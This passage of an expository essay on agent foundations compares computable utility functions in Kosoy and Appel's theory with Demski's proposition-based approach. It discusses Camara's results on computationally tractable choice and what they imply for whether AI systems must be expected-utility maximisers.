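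In Kosoy and Appel's first theory, the phlogiston lover's utility function would still be defined, because a program can simulate a world that contains phlogiston. But if the universe never runs such a program, the agent incurs the worst possible loss whatever it does. Its choices would then depend on unlikely hypotheses under which phlogiston exists, or it might build a computer to simulate phlogiston.

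A person would probably do something else. She might decide that what she had called "rich in phlogiston" was "ready to combine with oxygen", and care about that instead. Or she might decide that her old concern had rested on a mistake and drop it. Neither the old specification nor the new chemistry determines which policy is right, so the example supports Demski's claim that someone has to do philosophical work when concepts change. It doesn't support uncomputable utility, because a program could carry out either policy.

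### Computable but out of reach

Another reason Kosoy stays with computable utility functions is that she distrusts generalisation for its own sake. She thinks researchers should understand the simplest interesting case before they decide which generalisations they need, and that they don't yet understand the computable case well enough.

Other critics object that computability demands too little. A program that needs longer than the age of the universe still counts as computing its result. Even when each option is quick to evaluate, finding the best one may be extremely slow. Suppose a buyer must choose one of two diamonds from each of 60 boxes and wants the total weight to be as close as possible to a target. The buyer can evaluate a selection by adding 60 weights, but there are 2⁶⁰ selections, about a billion billion. If the weights are recorded to enough decimal places, no known method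 finds the best selection quickly in every case.

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, investigates how common this problem is. Camara's decision-maker cares about many quantities, such as the income from each of n investments, and chooses among gambles over them. Her choices are tractable if a Turing machine can make them in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description. Camara assumes standard conjectures about which problems are hard, such as P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions computers can check quickly but can't find quickly.

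Suppose first that the quantities are interchangeable, as dollars from different investments are. Maximising expected utility is then tractable only if the utility function is a sum of separate functions, u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ). An investor with such a function can consider each investment alone. But if she cares only about her total income, her utility function has this form only if she is indifferent to risk. An ordinary cautious investor therefore has a utility function that is easy to compute, but maximising its expected value is, in general, intractable.

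If the quantities aren't interchangeable, the condition is looser and each choice may interact with a limited number of others. For example, a consumer's needs for sunscreen and a winter coat both depend on where she lives. She can plan her purchases separately for each possible home and then choose the home.

Camara also proves a "choice trilemma". For many objectives, a decision-maker can't make choices that are tractable, satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and guarantee her some fixed fraction of the best possible result, though she can have any two of these. She can often guarantee a half or two thirds of the best result by using shortcuts that violate the axioms. If she insists on tractable choices that satisfy the axioms, she may get almost none of it.

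Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use this result to argue that advanced AI systems need not behave like maximisers of expected utility. They allow for exceptions if P equals NP, or if AI systems have resources vast enough to solve all the relevant problems in practice. Camara's results also concern only the hardest menus, and a buyer who meets only easy ones can do much better.

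The result weakens the argument that utility must be computable because an agent has to calculate with it. Requiring that an agent be able to use its utility function would also rule out many computable functions, including the cautious investor's. Kosoy can still defend computability as a useful first approximation. She and Appel list the speed of their own methods among the open questions, and they write that extending the theory to agents with limited computing power might require understanding how hard the bridge transform is to compute.

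Demski's approach doesn't escape the problem either. Camara's theorems apply to an agent's choices however it makes them, so storing desirabilities of propositions doesn't help if the agent's choices from these menus must still satisfy the axioms. The prices of an agent based on logical induction, however, become coherent only in the limit, so its choices on any given day may violate the axioms. The trilemma therefore doesn't prevent such an agent from being both tractable and nearly optimal, but the theorems about logical inductors don't guarantee it any fraction of the best result by a given date.

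Demski conceded in the comments on his post that stricter limits on computing power make both approaches implausible, to the extent that they involve infinitely large representations. He still thought propositions were more plausible for a limited agent because, unlike complete worlds, they are compact.
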